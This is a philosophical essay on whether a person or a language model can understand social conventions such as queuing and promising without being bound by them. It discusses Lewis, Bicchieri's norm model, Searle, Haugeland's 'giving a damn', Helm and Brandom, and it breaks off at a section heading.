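# Whether understanding a social convention requires being bound by it, and what this means for language models

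## What social conventions are, and the argument that models cannot share in them

A social convention is a regularity that members of a group follow because they expect one another to follow it, when another regularity would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the standard example. Philosophers also count forms of dress, money and the meanings of words among the likely cases, most of which arose without an explicit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) credits the first systematic account to David Hume, who gave the example of two men rowing a boat in time with each other without having promised to do so.

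Language models, computer systems that learn to produce text, can now discuss manners, contracts and queues at length. Some philosophers deny that these systems understand such conventions, because the systems are not bound by them. Their argument relies on the general claim that nobody can fully understand a convention without being bound by it.

Queuing and promising are two ordinary examples of social conventions. At one shop, customers queue from the left end of the counter, and the shop assistant serves whoever has waited longest. Anyone who walks straight to the front can expect stares or a sharp word, and most people would feel awkward doing it. Elsewhere, a woman borrows a ladder and tells her neighbour, "I promise to bring it back on Friday." She now owes him its return by then, and he may complain on Saturday if she hasn't brought it back.

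These examples involve three kinds of rule. Starting the line on the left is a convention, since starting it on the right would have worked as well. The rule against pushing in is a social norm, which people follow on condition that enough others follow it and think it ought to be followed, and it requires each customer to wait. The promise falls under an institutional rule, which creates a status (such as being under a promise, being married or being money) that exists only because people accept it.

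### Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

David Lewis began *Convention* (1969) with coordination problems, in which two or more people must each choose an action and the best choice for each depends on what the others choose. His eleven examples include friends trying to meet, campers who should look for firewood in different directions, and guests who would wear tuxedos or clown suits depending on what the others will wear. In each example, a person decides by working out what the others will do.

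A convention, for Lewis, is a regularity that solves a problem of this kind when it keeps recurring. A regularity R in the behaviour of a population is a convention if five things hold whenever the situation arises, and if it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
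3. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each person prefers universal conformity to R, provided that at least all but one conform.
5. There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with R, that everyone would likewise prefer to see followed by all if at least all but one followed it.

Lewis later relaxed the conditions to allow for occasional exceptions. The fifth clause captures the arbitrariness of conventions.

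A simple game shows why such a regularity sustains itself. Two customers enter by different doors, find an unmarked counter, and must each go to its left or right end. If they choose the same end, a line forms and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, there is confusion and each gets 0.

| | Second customer: left | Second customer: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First customer: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First customer: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

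If both go left, a customer who alone switches to the right drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The same holds if both go right. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Lewis's fourth clause is stricter because it also requires each customer to want the *other* not to switch, as both do here.

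Before the line exists, each customer has to guess where the other will go. If $p$ is the first customer's confidence that the second will go left, her average payoff is $p$ for going left and $1-p$ for going right, so she should go left if $p$ is above one half. If the left end is nearer the door, so that meeting there is worth 2 to each, going left pays $2p$ on average, and she should go left if $p$ is above one third. Yet a line on the right, once established, is still an equilibrium, because anyone who switched ends alone would get 0 instead of 1. A group can therefore be stuck with the worse of two conventions even when every member sees that it is worse.

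A convention doesn't need a written rule or an announcement. Understanding Society's *Searle on social ontology* quotes Lewis's story of his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back while the other person waited. Newcomers heard about the practice or learned it from experience.

Lewis does not mention sanctions or felt pressure in his five clauses. Sanctions are responses that reward compliance or penalise a breach, and felt pressure is the experience of being pushed by a rule, as in embarrassment or guilt. Feelings can still shape people's preferences. Lewis observes that a guest who turned up in the wrong clothes would be embarrassed, which is one reason for the guest to prefer to match, but a preference with any other source would also satisfy the definition. Lewis did expect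 conventions to attract sanctions, because someone who breaks one acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, and people tend to respond with reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of social life, replied that this tendency does not make obligation part of what a convention is.

### Norms that cost something to follow

Pushing in differs from choosing an end of the counter because a customer who jumps the queue gains by it, at least if the others stay put. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who works on the experimental study of norms, reserves the term "social norm" for rules that deal with such conflicts. Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to situations of this type, and prefer to conform to it on condition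 that they expect enough others to conform (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others expect them to conform (a normative expectation). For some people the normative expectation has to include the possibility of sanctions, while for others it only has to seem legitimate. Bicchieri also allows that a group may never enforce a social norm.

Knowing the rule and preferring to follow it are thus separate clauses, and Bicchieri's utility function separates them numerically. For player $i$ and a combination of choices $s$,

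$$U_i(s)=\pi_i(s)-k_i\,\max_{s_{-j}\in L_{-j}}\;\max_{m\neq j}\{\pi_m(N_j(s_{-j}),s_{-j})-\pi_m(s),\,0\}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s material payoff. $N_j$ is the norm for player $j$, a function from what the others do to what $j$ ought to do, and $L_{-j}$ is the set of the others' choices for which there is such a norm. The expression in braces is how much another player $m$ loses when $j$ breaks the norm instead of complying. The number $k_i$, zero or greater, is player $i$'s sensitivity to the norm. With two players, the formula reduces to the material payoff minus, if someone has broken the norm, $k_i$ times the victim's loss.

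Suppose two customers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which private and joint advantage conflict. If both wait their turn, each gets 3. If one pushes in while the other waits, the one who pushes in gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both push in, each gets 1. The norm is to wait if the other person waits, and there is no norm for when the other person pushes in.

| First customer | Second customer | Material payoff to first | Utility to first | Utility if k = 1 |
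|---|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| pushes in | waits | 5 | 5 − 3k | 2 |
| waits | pushes in | 0 | −3k | −3 |
| pushes in | pushes in | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $k=0$ the game is unchanged, and pushing in is better whatever the other customer does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). Waiting becomes the best response to waiting when 3 exceeds $5-3k$, which happens when $k$ is greater than two-thirds. If both customers are that sensitive, the dilemma becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both push. Expectations then matter as they did for Lewis. A customer with $k=1$ should wait only if more than 80 per cent sure that the other will. This threshold drops to about 64 per cent at $k=2$ and never falls below 50 per cent, however large $k$ grows.

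A customer with $k=0$ can know everything about the queue that her neighbours know: what the rule is, when it applies, who would be breaking it and how much the victim would lose from each breach. She can believe, correctly, that the others follow the rule and expect her to follow it. But she lacks the preference for following it herself, so she pushes in whenever she can get away with it. If onlookers can punish her, she may wait, but only because the punishment changes her material payoffs.

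This shows that knowing a norm and being sensitive to it are distinct in the model. It does not show that a person could acquire the knowledge without ever having had the sensitivity. Bicchieri offers the definition as a "rational reconstruction" and does not claim that people deliberate this way. The model also leaves open what $k$ measures. For Bicchieri, being sensitive to a norm means disliking both breaking it and being the victim of a breach, and shame and guilt only reinforce a tendency to conform that rests on expectations. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) describes a later version in which the norm term does represent an anticipated negative emotion. That term disappears if $k$ is zero or if the player does not believe that the others will follow some rule.

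People can also show that they understand a norm by avoiding situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could put them in debt by offering help. An observer who counted only acts of reciprocity would have missed the norm.

### Rules that create a status

Neither Lewis's clauses nor Bicchieri's function describes how a promise creates an obligation. No obligation about the ladder exists until the woman speaks. John Searle's formula for such cases is "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper (X) counts as money (Y) in a certain country (C). Saying "I promise" counts as undertaking an obligation when the speaker is serious and is addressing someone able to take up the promise. The paper and the sounds have these powers because people collectively recognise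 that they do, not because of their physical nature.

Searle calls the assigned role a status function, and the rights and duties that come with it deontic powers. The neighbour may now demand the ladder or release the woman from her promise, and she must return it unless he releases her. Searle argues in *Human Social Reality and Language* that deontic powers, once people recognise them, give reasons for action that do not depend on anyone's desires, so the woman has a reason to return the ladder on Friday even if she would much rather keep it. On this account, a promiser needs a recognised status. Hume had explained the same case by sanctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that someone who uses this form of words expresses a resolution and accepts liability to a penalty for failing to carry it out. His account therefore requires a promiser to have something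 to lose.

Searle also holds that speech acts create all institutional facts, which might seem to let a system that works only in words create them too. A reviewer of Searle's *Making the Social World*, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2010, thought this claim far too strong. If everyone treated certain objects as money, they would be money without anyone saying so, and a mindless machine that made the sounds "This is money" would not give anything that status. The machine was a passing example, but it anticipates the later dispute about language models. The reviewer assumed that no thought lay behind the machine's words, and whether this is true of language models is in question.

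### How language models are made and used

A language model is an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network processes text and code, often trillions of words, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting "base model" continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample prompts with suitable answers, and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless output. Developers can also run the finished model as an agent. A surrounding program gives it a task, carries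 out the actions its output specifies, and feeds the results back as text. Such an agent can take a place in a booking queue or send a supplier the words "we promise to pay on Friday".

### The argument in premises

The case against attributing an understanding of conventions to such systems runs as follows.

1. To understand a convention, one must be able to take part in it.
2. Taking part involves anticipating sanctions and feeling pressure to conform.
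3. A system that only reproduces what people say about conventions does neither.
4. A language model is a system of that kind.

Therefore a language model does not understand conventions. It can simulate a rule by producing the words and acts of people who follow it, but it cannot be bound by the rule as they are. The same is true of institutional rules. For example, a model can imitate making a promise without being obliged to keep it.

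Premise 1 has its roots in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. In a recent version, *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026) contrasts a machine whose output matches the pattern of addition with someone who follows the rule of addition. The rule-follower belongs to a practice in which other people can evaluate and correct the performance, and the performer can justify it. Premise 2 draws support from the psychology of norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as rules that typically show up in regular behaviour kept in place by sanctions and social pressure. This is a fact about groups, however, and a queue may need only some of its customers to mind queue-jumping.

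*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the fullest recent statement of the premises about machines. It argues that taking part in norms requires experience, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and accountability. On this view, people use language models within their practices much as they use other tools, and the models are not participants. The paper responds in part to the philosopher Gubelmann, who contends that training on human feedback does bring models into some norm-governed linguistic practices. It replies that a model does not take the reward signal as a reason and cannot reflect on whether to accept it. This seems right as a description of training, since the signal goes to an algorithm that alters the weights. But it leaves open what the trained model does later, when a user tells it in plain words that it has broken a rule and asks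 it to explain itself.

The premises also don't support the conclusion as stated, because premise 1 concerns what a system is *able* to do and premise 3 concerns what it does. A sleeping customer anticipates no sanctions and feels no pressure, but she still understands queues. To reach the conclusion, premise 3 must be that the system *cannot* do these things, and premise 4 then needs more support than the way models are trained. Millière and Buckner call the inference that a model which learned by predicting tokens can do nothing but predict tokens the "redescription fallacy". The word "only" in premise 3 makes that inference easy to draw.

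### What "understand" and "commitment" may mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which covers at least five abilities.

| To understand is to... | At the counter | With the promise |
|---|---|---|
| talk correctly | explain that newcomers go to the back | explain that the neighbour can release the woman from her word |
| predict | foresee the stares when someone pushes in | foresee a complaint on Saturday |
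| act | go to the back | return the ladder on Friday |
| learn a new rule | work out from other customers that this shop uses numbered tickets | discover that in this family "I'll try" counts as a promise |
| grasp the point | see why people let someone who feels faint go first | see why a flood excuses a late return and a good film does not |

Premise 1 is hard to believe of the first ability, since a historian can explain the etiquette of a court that no longer exists. It is almost as hard to believe of prediction, given the customer with $k=0$. The ability to act needs more care, because the premise could become trivially true. If taking part only means going to the back of the line, then a machine that goes to the back takes part.

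Learning a new rule is a more demanding test. *Reading the Room* (2026) treats norms as patterns of behaviour that a group maintains by sanctioning violations, and defines normative competence as the ability to find out which rules a particular group enforces and to act on them. Norms can shift within a single interaction. Some are "silly rules", which the group enforces vigorously even though they have no bearing on anyone's material welfare. And a sanction often carries no explicit information about which rule the offender broke. A newcomer who gets a frown at the counter has to work out whether she stood in the wrong place, spoke too loudly or failed to take a ticket. Anyone who learns this way must come to anticipate sanctions, which is one half of premise 2. The other half, that they must also *feel* something, may well not hold here.

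The remaining case is grasping the point of a convention, where the argument is most plausible. Someone may hold that only a person who knows what it is to be let down can see the difference between the flood and the film. This is a substantive claim, and neither Lewis's nor Bicchieri's definitions imply it.

*On General Language Understanding* (2023), by the computational linguist David Schlangen, distinguishes between symptoms and signals of understanding, a distinction that applies to all five abilities. Standard tests compare a system's response with an expected one and treat a match as a symptom of some inner state. In real conversation, speakers signal that they have understood, and in doing so offer a social commitment that they can then be asked to justify.

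"Commitment" is no clearer a word than "understanding", and it can mean three things. The first is felt pressure. The second is acceptance, which means treating a rule as a standard for one's own conduct and as a ground for criticising breaches, whatever one feels. The third is normative standing, which someone has when others treat them as having commitments and entitlements and as answerable for them. The sociologist Talcott Parsons tied acceptance closely to feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), he held that people who have absorbed a norm find conformity good and typically feel guilt or shame at the prospect of deviating. The same entry describes the account of Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013), which is much closer to normative standing because it holds that accountability to one another distinguishes norms from mere shared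 practices.

A person can feel pressure to follow a rule, accept it, or be rightly held to it without the other two. Bicchieri describes women who wear a veil under strong social pressure because they believe others think they should, though they do not think so themselves. Someone who borrows a neighbour's ladder with a promise they never mean to keep may feel no pressure and not accept the rule, yet the neighbour is right to hold them to their word. And a person may always keep to the queue, and object when others do not, without ever feeling embarrassed or guilty.

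Writers on language models often don't separate these. The philosopher Tanner Leighton grants models "norm-sensitivity", the capacity to track linguistic norms and adapt to them, but denies them "norm-responsibility", the capacity to own commitments and bear accountability for them. Norm-responsibility seems to combine acceptance (owning a commitment) with standing (bearing accountability), and a system might conceivably have one without the other. The list in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* is similarly mixed, since it includes both experience and accountability.

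The rival positions differ in what they mean by commitment. Those who think that understanding a rule means having something at stake in it accept the whole argument and take commitment to be felt pressure, or the exposure to harm that produces it. Schlangen keeps premise 1 but reinterprets premise 2. In *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), he distinguishes behaving as a norm prescribes from participating in it, which involves treating the norm as a reason that people can offer, request and challenge. On this reading, commitment in premise 2 depends on standing rather than feeling, so the conclusion about a model depends partly on how other people treat it. Schlangen himself doubts that commitment can ever be separated from human involvement.

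The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that an observer can understand the rules other people accept without accepting them too, which is a reason to deny premise 1. A follower of Lewis would deny that premise 2 is true of conventions, because expectations and preferences are enough to take part in them.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) also challenges the contrast between people and models on which premises 3 and 4 rely. In its theory, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and a norm is behaviour encouraged by a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval. The theory models human decisions as "predictive pattern completion", in which a person in a given situation produces a likely continuation of what has gone before, as a language model does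 with text. If this is a good account of the customer who goes to the back of the line without thinking, then reproducing a pattern cannot by itself disqualify a model from sharing in a convention. Leibo and colleagues defend their account as useful, but do not present it as a description of what people really are. A defender of premise 3 can therefore accept that it is useful and still argue that the customer, unlike the model, would be embarrassed to break the convention.

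## The view that understanding a rule means having something at stake in it

The premise that nobody can understand a convention without being able to take part in it owes much to an example in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write out the series "add 2", and the pupil gets it right as far as 1000. He then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he is going on in the same way as before. The numbers he wrote earlier can't settle who is right, because they fit two different rules for the nth term:

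$$f(n)=2n \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(n)=\begin{cases}2n & \text{if } n\le 500\\ 4n-1000 & \text{if } n>500\end{cases}$$

The teacher could add an instruction, such as "do the same after 1000 as you did before it", but the pupil might interpret "the same" in his own way too. Any interpretation of a rule is one more thing that somebody has to apply. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they call obeying the rule or going against it.

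In another passage, which *The Hardness of the Logical 'Must'* quotes, Wittgenstein imagines someone who denies that a rule of inference compels him and has an answer to every complaint. Such a person "may reply like a rational person and yet not be playing our game". That looks like a warning against trusting fluent talk, and a critic of language models can use it as one. But Wittgenstein doesn't mention stakes here, and the difficulty about finite examples applies to people as much as to machines, since customers at a counter have also seen only a limited number of queues.

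Peter Winch, a British philosopher, applied the point to the study of society in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that people can follow a rule only if they could also get it wrong. His test is whether it makes sense to distinguish a right from a wrong way of doing what the person is doing. The person has to grasp the standard but doesn't have to be able to state the rule. A ticket machine that skips from 41 to 43 has gone wrong only by the shop's standard, whereas a customer who joins the wrong end of the line has failed to meet a standard she was trying to meet. Winch contrasted a dog conditioned to balance a lump of sugar on its nose with a pupil who knows how to go on from what his teachers showed him.

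*Winch on Following a Rule* reports Alasdair MacIntyre's objection that many conscious actions have no right or wrong way of doing them. This matters little for conventions, which do have one. The same essay makes the more damaging point that a rule can fit someone's conduct without guiding it, just as an observer can plot a migration on a map that the birds don't steer by. *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (2000) finds the claims about individuals in Winch's book persuasive, but none of its claims about society well established. The argument from mistakes belongs with the claims about individuals. It gives premise 1 some support, but the stake it requires is small. A rule-follower must treat getting it right as different from getting it wrong, but need not care much about the difference.

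### What a chess player has to insist on

The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) set a much stronger condition, holding that "giving a damn" is essential to having a mind. The phrase became the title of *Giving a Damn* (2016), a collection of essays on his work. His favourite example was chess. In a 1929 conversation quoted by Gustafsson (2014), Wittgenstein had remarked that nobody can tell from looking at pieces of wood whether they are pawns or bishops, because "a pawn is the sum of rules for its moves". Haugeland agreed, and thought bottle caps would do as well as carved pieces, provided each cap stood for the same piece throughout the game.

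*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical paper on Haugeland's *Having Thought* (1998), describes two sorts of skill that Haugeland thinks a player needs in a game such as chess. Mundane skills are abilities to recognise and handle the things in the game, such as telling that a piece is a bishop and moving it along a diagonal. Constitutive skills are abilities to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules that make it chess. Haugeland claims that mundane skills can be exercised correctly or incorrectly only if the player uses constitutive skills to monitor them.

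Suppose, for example, that a chess player sees a bishop on a light square, looks away while her opponent moves it, and then sees it on a dark one. The two sightings conflict only because of how bishops move. If the bishop's column is $c$ and its row is $r$, a move of $k$ squares changes each of them by $k$, up or down, so $c+r$ changes by $2k$, by $-2k$ or not at all. Whether $c+r$ is odd or even therefore stays the same, and since this determines the colour of the square, a bishop never leaves the colour it started on.

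1. She notices that the position is impossible under the rules, although she can picture it perfectly well. Haugeland calls the range of things that are conceivable but impossible the "excluded zone", and he thinks every game needs one.
2. She insists on the rule. If she let bishops change colour whenever they seemed to, one sighting could never show that another was mistaken.
3. She looks for what went wrong and corrects it. Perhaps she misread the first square, or her opponent's sleeve caught the piece, or he cheated.
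4. If nothing restores legal play, she changes her grasp of the rules, which for Haugeland means changing the game, or she gives the game up.

Haugeland describes the attitude behind this as "a resolve not to stand for it" when things fail to accord with the standards. The resolve includes a readiness to give up, since a player who would carry on whatever happened would not be holding the moves to any standard. He later called this attitude existential commitment, drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. His model is the scientist who abandons a whole framework that has stopped working, and who risks her idea of who she is by doing so. Commitment in this sense is acceptance with something at stake. People usually feel the stake as pressure, but a pang of embarrassment would not be enough, because someone can feel a pang and do nothing about the bishop.

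A chess program can do some of this. It rejects illegal moves, and a programmer could make it halt at an impossible position and search the record for the error. Haugeland objects that none of this matters to the program. On his later account, a commitment is something a person keeps up despite being free to take it back, and a program with fixed rules has no such freedom. Its programmers are the ones who insist on the rules, and they will fix the program if it starts to break them. This answer fits an old-fashioned chess engine better than a language model, which may play an illegal move, concede the error when a user points it out, or suggest a different game. A defender of Haugeland has to add that the model has nothing at stake in these responses either.

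Haugeland used chess differently in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", where he first complained that computers don't give a damn. There he set chess apart from ordinary conversation as one of "a few highly restricted domains", along with analysing mass spectra and booking airline seats. The airline example makes it harder to extend his argument to every convention, since booking a seat involves conventions such as a queue, a price and a contract.

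### The argument applied to language models

In *Haugeland's understanding* (*Continental Philosophy Review*), Lemelin (2025) revisits Haugeland's 1979 essay with language models in mind. In that essay, Haugeland described four "holisms", or ways in which making sense of a piece of language depends on a larger whole.

The simplest of the four kinds of holism, the holism of intentional interpretation, is what a sceptic checks when deciding whether an unfamiliar system really plays chess. She needs a consistent way of picking out its inputs and outputs and a manual for reading them as moves, and then she plays against it. Each move makes sense only given the moves before it. Common-sense holism brings in background knowledge. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader has to know about drying raincoats to see that "it" means the raincoat. In situation holism,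 a sentence's meaning depends on the whole plot, as in a detective story with scattered clues. Existential holism concerns the reader rather than the text. Haugeland wrote that guilt, folly and self-respect can matter only to a being that cares about its own lasting identity, and that only such a being can read.

Lemelin accepts that current models pass the first three. ChatGPT resolved the raincoat sentence and gave a sensible reason, and researchers who ran the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best-known test of such ambiguities, have conceded that language models beat it. This concession removes the argument that earlier critics relied on most, that machines would never manage common sense.

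Lemelin's remaining claim is about how the four holisms fit together. On an additive view, understanding is machinery that people and computers share, and people have something extra, perhaps a sense of self. Engineers who expect understanding to arrive with more data or another module hold this view, and so do critics who think that one special ingredient is missing. Lemelin defends a transformative view, adapted from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason makes human perception a different capacity from animal perception rather than adding a layer to a shared one. Lemelin thinks caring transforms understanding in the same way. A being that cares inherits a past, absorbs itself in present routines and projects itself into a future. Lemelin matches the first three holisms to these aspects of time and argues that nobody could build them separately and then join them up.

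The usual reply is that birds and aeroplanes both fly, although only birds flap their wings. Lemelin answers that this comparison assumes what is in dispute, that the human and machine capacities are the same capacity realised in two ways. The two may therefore produce the same sentences and still differ in kind. This seems right as an account of what is logically possible. It also means that no performance, however good, could count against the view, so support for the view has to come from something other than performance.

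Some of that support comes from responsibility, which Lemelin identifies with giving a damn. A biologist takes responsibility for a result by repeating an experiment that came out oddly and, in the extreme case, by admitting that the framework behind it has failed. The "death" that matters here is the collapse of such a framework and of the self-understanding that depended on it, which a system with no world to lose cannot face. As evidence that models are indifferent, Lemelin cites a news report about a lawsuit in which a mother alleged that a chatbot led her son to kill himself. The allegation is grave, but a harmful reply could come from indifference, poor judgement or bad design, and people who care a great deal have also said disastrous things. The article therefore comes closer to assuming that models do not care than to showing it.

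Two recent works suggest that the disagreement is about whether understanding can be divided into kinds. Stokhof's *On Travelling Concepts* (2025) draws on Wittgenstein for a pluralist view of concepts that move between domains, using talk of understanding in generative AI as its example. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and offer several ways to specify each. They think that language models appear to have some understanding of language. If understanding can be divided in this way, a model might understand that newcomers go to the back of the line without understanding what it is to lose one's place after an hour's wait. Lemelin would reject the division because, on a transformative view, caring alters understanding even in the simplest case, though that is where the view is hardest to believe.

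### How far chess resembles a queue

Haugeland himself distinguished chess from ordinary social conventions, which weakens others' attempts to apply his argument to those conventions. He called greetings and dance steps "merely instituted". A whole community can't be wrong about how its members greet one another in the way it can be wrong about the weather, because if everyone used a different gesture, that gesture would be the greeting. His argument for commitment begins from the need to explain how everybody could be mistaken about something, and that need doesn't arise for greetings. A newcomer can still bow when she should shake hands, but we can explain her mistake just by pointing to what the others do.

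The end of the counter where people queue is "merely instituted" in the same way. So Haugeland's strongest reason for requiring commitment does not apply to what Lewis called conventions. It may apply to some of what people build on conventions, such as a system of contracts, where one finding can clash with another.

Breaches raise a different problem for the chess model. Strictly speaking, an illegal move in chess is not a move at all. But when someone pushes into a queue, the other customers see a breach and still think there is a queue. A broken promise is also still a promise. The chess model works quite well where institutional rules make something impossible, as when a passer-by tries to release the woman from her promise about the ladder. It works badly for social norms, which survive some disobedience and would hardly be needed if nobody could disobey them.

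*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* raises a related objection to the whole account. For Haugeland, constitutive standards can prove unworkable but never false. If people found that all the creatures they called cats had always been robots, he would have to say that there had been no cats. It seems more natural to say that people had been wrong about what cats are. His treatment of belief has the same problem. If rationality is a constitutive standard for beliefs, then inconsistent beliefs are as impossible as illegal chess moves, yet nearly everyone has some. The paper allows that standards immune from error may be plausible for actual games. They may be plausible for conventions too, but then a person who holds to a convention, such as queuing to buy bread, risks much less than a scientist does, and Haugeland's phrase "having everything at stake" describes that person poorly.

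### Whether stakes are needed to understand or only to be responsible

An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) uses Haugeland to argue that algorithms are incapable of responsibility and that people have nevertheless given them grave responsibilities. This conclusion is narrower than Lemelin's, and the chess argument supports it better. Noticing that the bishop is on the wrong colour requires knowing the rules. Upholding them requires insisting, correcting and being prepared to give up, which someone who notices the error could leave to others.

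An interpreter at a wedding has to understand the vows well enough to translate them and to notice if the groom's answer doesn't amount to a vow, but she makes no vow herself. A defender of Haugeland can reply that she cares about translating accurately and has no doubt made promises of her own. That is true of any human interpreter, but it doesn't show that caring is what enables her to tell a vow from a joke.

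The best argument for the stronger conclusion goes back to the second step in the chess example. Unless someone insists on the rule, nothing counts as breaking it, and there is then no rule to understand. This shows that a rule needs people who hold to it, but leaves open whether someone who understands the rule must be one of them. At the wedding, the couple and the registrar insist on the rule, and the interpreter can rely on them to do so. A critic may answer that a model's understanding would then be parasitic on ours. Perhaps it would, but the interpreter's understanding of this couple's vows also depends on other people's commitment, and nobody denies that she understands them.

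Haugeland's account allows someone to understand a convention without caring about it. Someone bored by chess can still spot an illegal move, and the customer in the previous section whose sensitivity to the norm was zero knew everything about the queue. The caring Haugeland had in mind is about who one is as a whole, so only total indifference would remove understanding. This protects the view from easy counterexamples, but it changes premise 1. Understanding a convention now depends on being someone to whom something matters, rather than on being ready to take part in that convention, so the stares and sharp words at the counter no longer have a special role.

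Human cases are unlikely to settle whether even this weaker claim is true, because people with intact knowledge of rules but weak feelings about them still care about something. A test would need an imaginary case, such as a chess arbiter who wakes up one morning caring about nothing at all. It is hard to believe that she could no longer tell whether a king was in check. A defender might reply that she is relying on skills she acquired while she still cared. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people learn rules, so it needs evidence about learning and does not follow from what a rule is.

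### Commitment as something people undertake together

Haugeland took existential commitment to be an individual matter. In a line quoted by the philosopher Steven Crowell, its authority "comes from nowhere other than itself". Crowell also reports Joseph Rouse's objection, taken from Kierkegaard, that such authority resembles that of a king in a country where revolution is legitimate. If the chess player alone binds herself to the rules, she can release herself as soon as a bishop turns up on the wrong colour, and it is hard to see how she was ever bound. Haugeland regarded the freedom to take back a commitment as the heaviest of burdens. That may be true for a scientist who has spent thirty years in a failing field, but most people waiting in a queue don't carry such a burden.

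The philosopher Bennett Helm looks for the missing authority in other people. He argues that Haugeland was mistaken to make the commitment individual, because the world it is meant to disclose is shared. People undertake the commitment jointly, through reactive attitudes such as resentment, gratitude, indignation, guilt and trust. If the borrowed ladder does not come back on Friday, the neighbour resents it, the woman feels guilty, and a friend who hears the story disapproves. Each response makes sense in light of the others. Helm argues that such patterns make a norm *ours* and give each member of the group the authority to hold the rest to it, and that a person can take responsibility only because others can hold her responsible.

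Helm acknowledges that the account is circular. Resentment is appropriate only towards a responsible agent, and someone is a responsible agent partly because she is an appropriate target of resentment. He thinks the circle is harmless because neither comes first and both depend on the wider pattern. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Haugeland and Wilfrid Sellars, also holds that rules have a social dimension.

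Helm's version suits conventions better than Haugeland's does, because queuing and promising a neighbour something both involve other people. On Helm's account, a responsible agent needs the capacity for reactive attitudes, which it can develop and keep only as a member of a community whose members respect one another. A language model would therefore need something like guilt and resentment of its own, and a group that was right to direct such attitudes at it. Users do not become such a group merely by scolding a chatbot, since people also swear at ticket machines, which are not answerable to them. Brandom's account of speakers as holders of commitments and entitlements also gives other people a part in deciding who is bound, but it does not require emotion as Helm's does.

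Helm's work on love addresses how people enter such a community. A small child may have no motive for being tidy, or for being moral. He argues that a loving caregiver can nevertheless give the child access to reasons for both, so that the child comes to share a concern it did not begin with. Others can therefore start to teach someone a rule and hold them to it before they have a stake in it, but the learner must be capable of acquiring one. A child can do so by building on its existing attachment to the caregiver.

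## The view that taking part is a standing granted by other participants

The philosopher Robert Brandom compares conversation to a game in which all the players keep score. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he treats an assertion as a move that changes people's commitments and entitlements. A commitment is something others may hold the speaker to, and an entitlement is a licence to say or do something. Each player keeps a separate record of the others' commitments and entitlements, so two players can disagree about the score. For Brandom, understanding an assertion means knowing how it changes the score, that is, what follows from it, what it rules out and what would count as a reason for it.

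Suppose the neighbour hands over his ladder and tells the woman it will hold a hundred kilos. Her score might change as follows.

| What happens | The neighbour's position | What the woman may do |
|---|---|---|
| He makes the claim | committed to it, and entitled to it by default | repeat it to her brother, and send him to the neighbour if he has questions |
| She points to a cracked rung and asks how he knows | still committed, with his entitlement in doubt | wait for an answer before she climbs |
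| He shows her the maker's label | committed and entitled | rely on the claim again |
| She sees that the label belongs to a different ladder | committed but not entitled | demand a better reason or a retraction |
| He takes it back | no longer committed | stop citing him |

The neighbour is committed to more than he has thought about, including the ladder holding eighty kilos, even if he never considered that figure.

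When the woman promises to return the ladder on Friday, she commits herself to an action, and the neighbour becomes entitled to expect it. He can challenge her by asking whether she will be away that day, and she can answer that her sister will carry it round. She can't cancel the promise by announcing that she has changed her mind, although the neighbour could take back his claim about the ladder on his own. The commitment stays on her score unless he releases her. Commitment here means normative standing, so neither score includes guilt or embarrassment.

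Neither the regular behaviour of Wittgenstein's pupil nor an explicit instruction settles how the pupil ought to continue, so Brandom concludes that people follow rules by belonging to a practice whose members treat performances as right or wrong. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, applies this to language models and argues that they have only the regular behaviour. The argument makes a good case that correctness needs a community of assessors, but it leaves open what someone has to do, or have, to belong to that community.

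### Conforming to a norm and taking part in it

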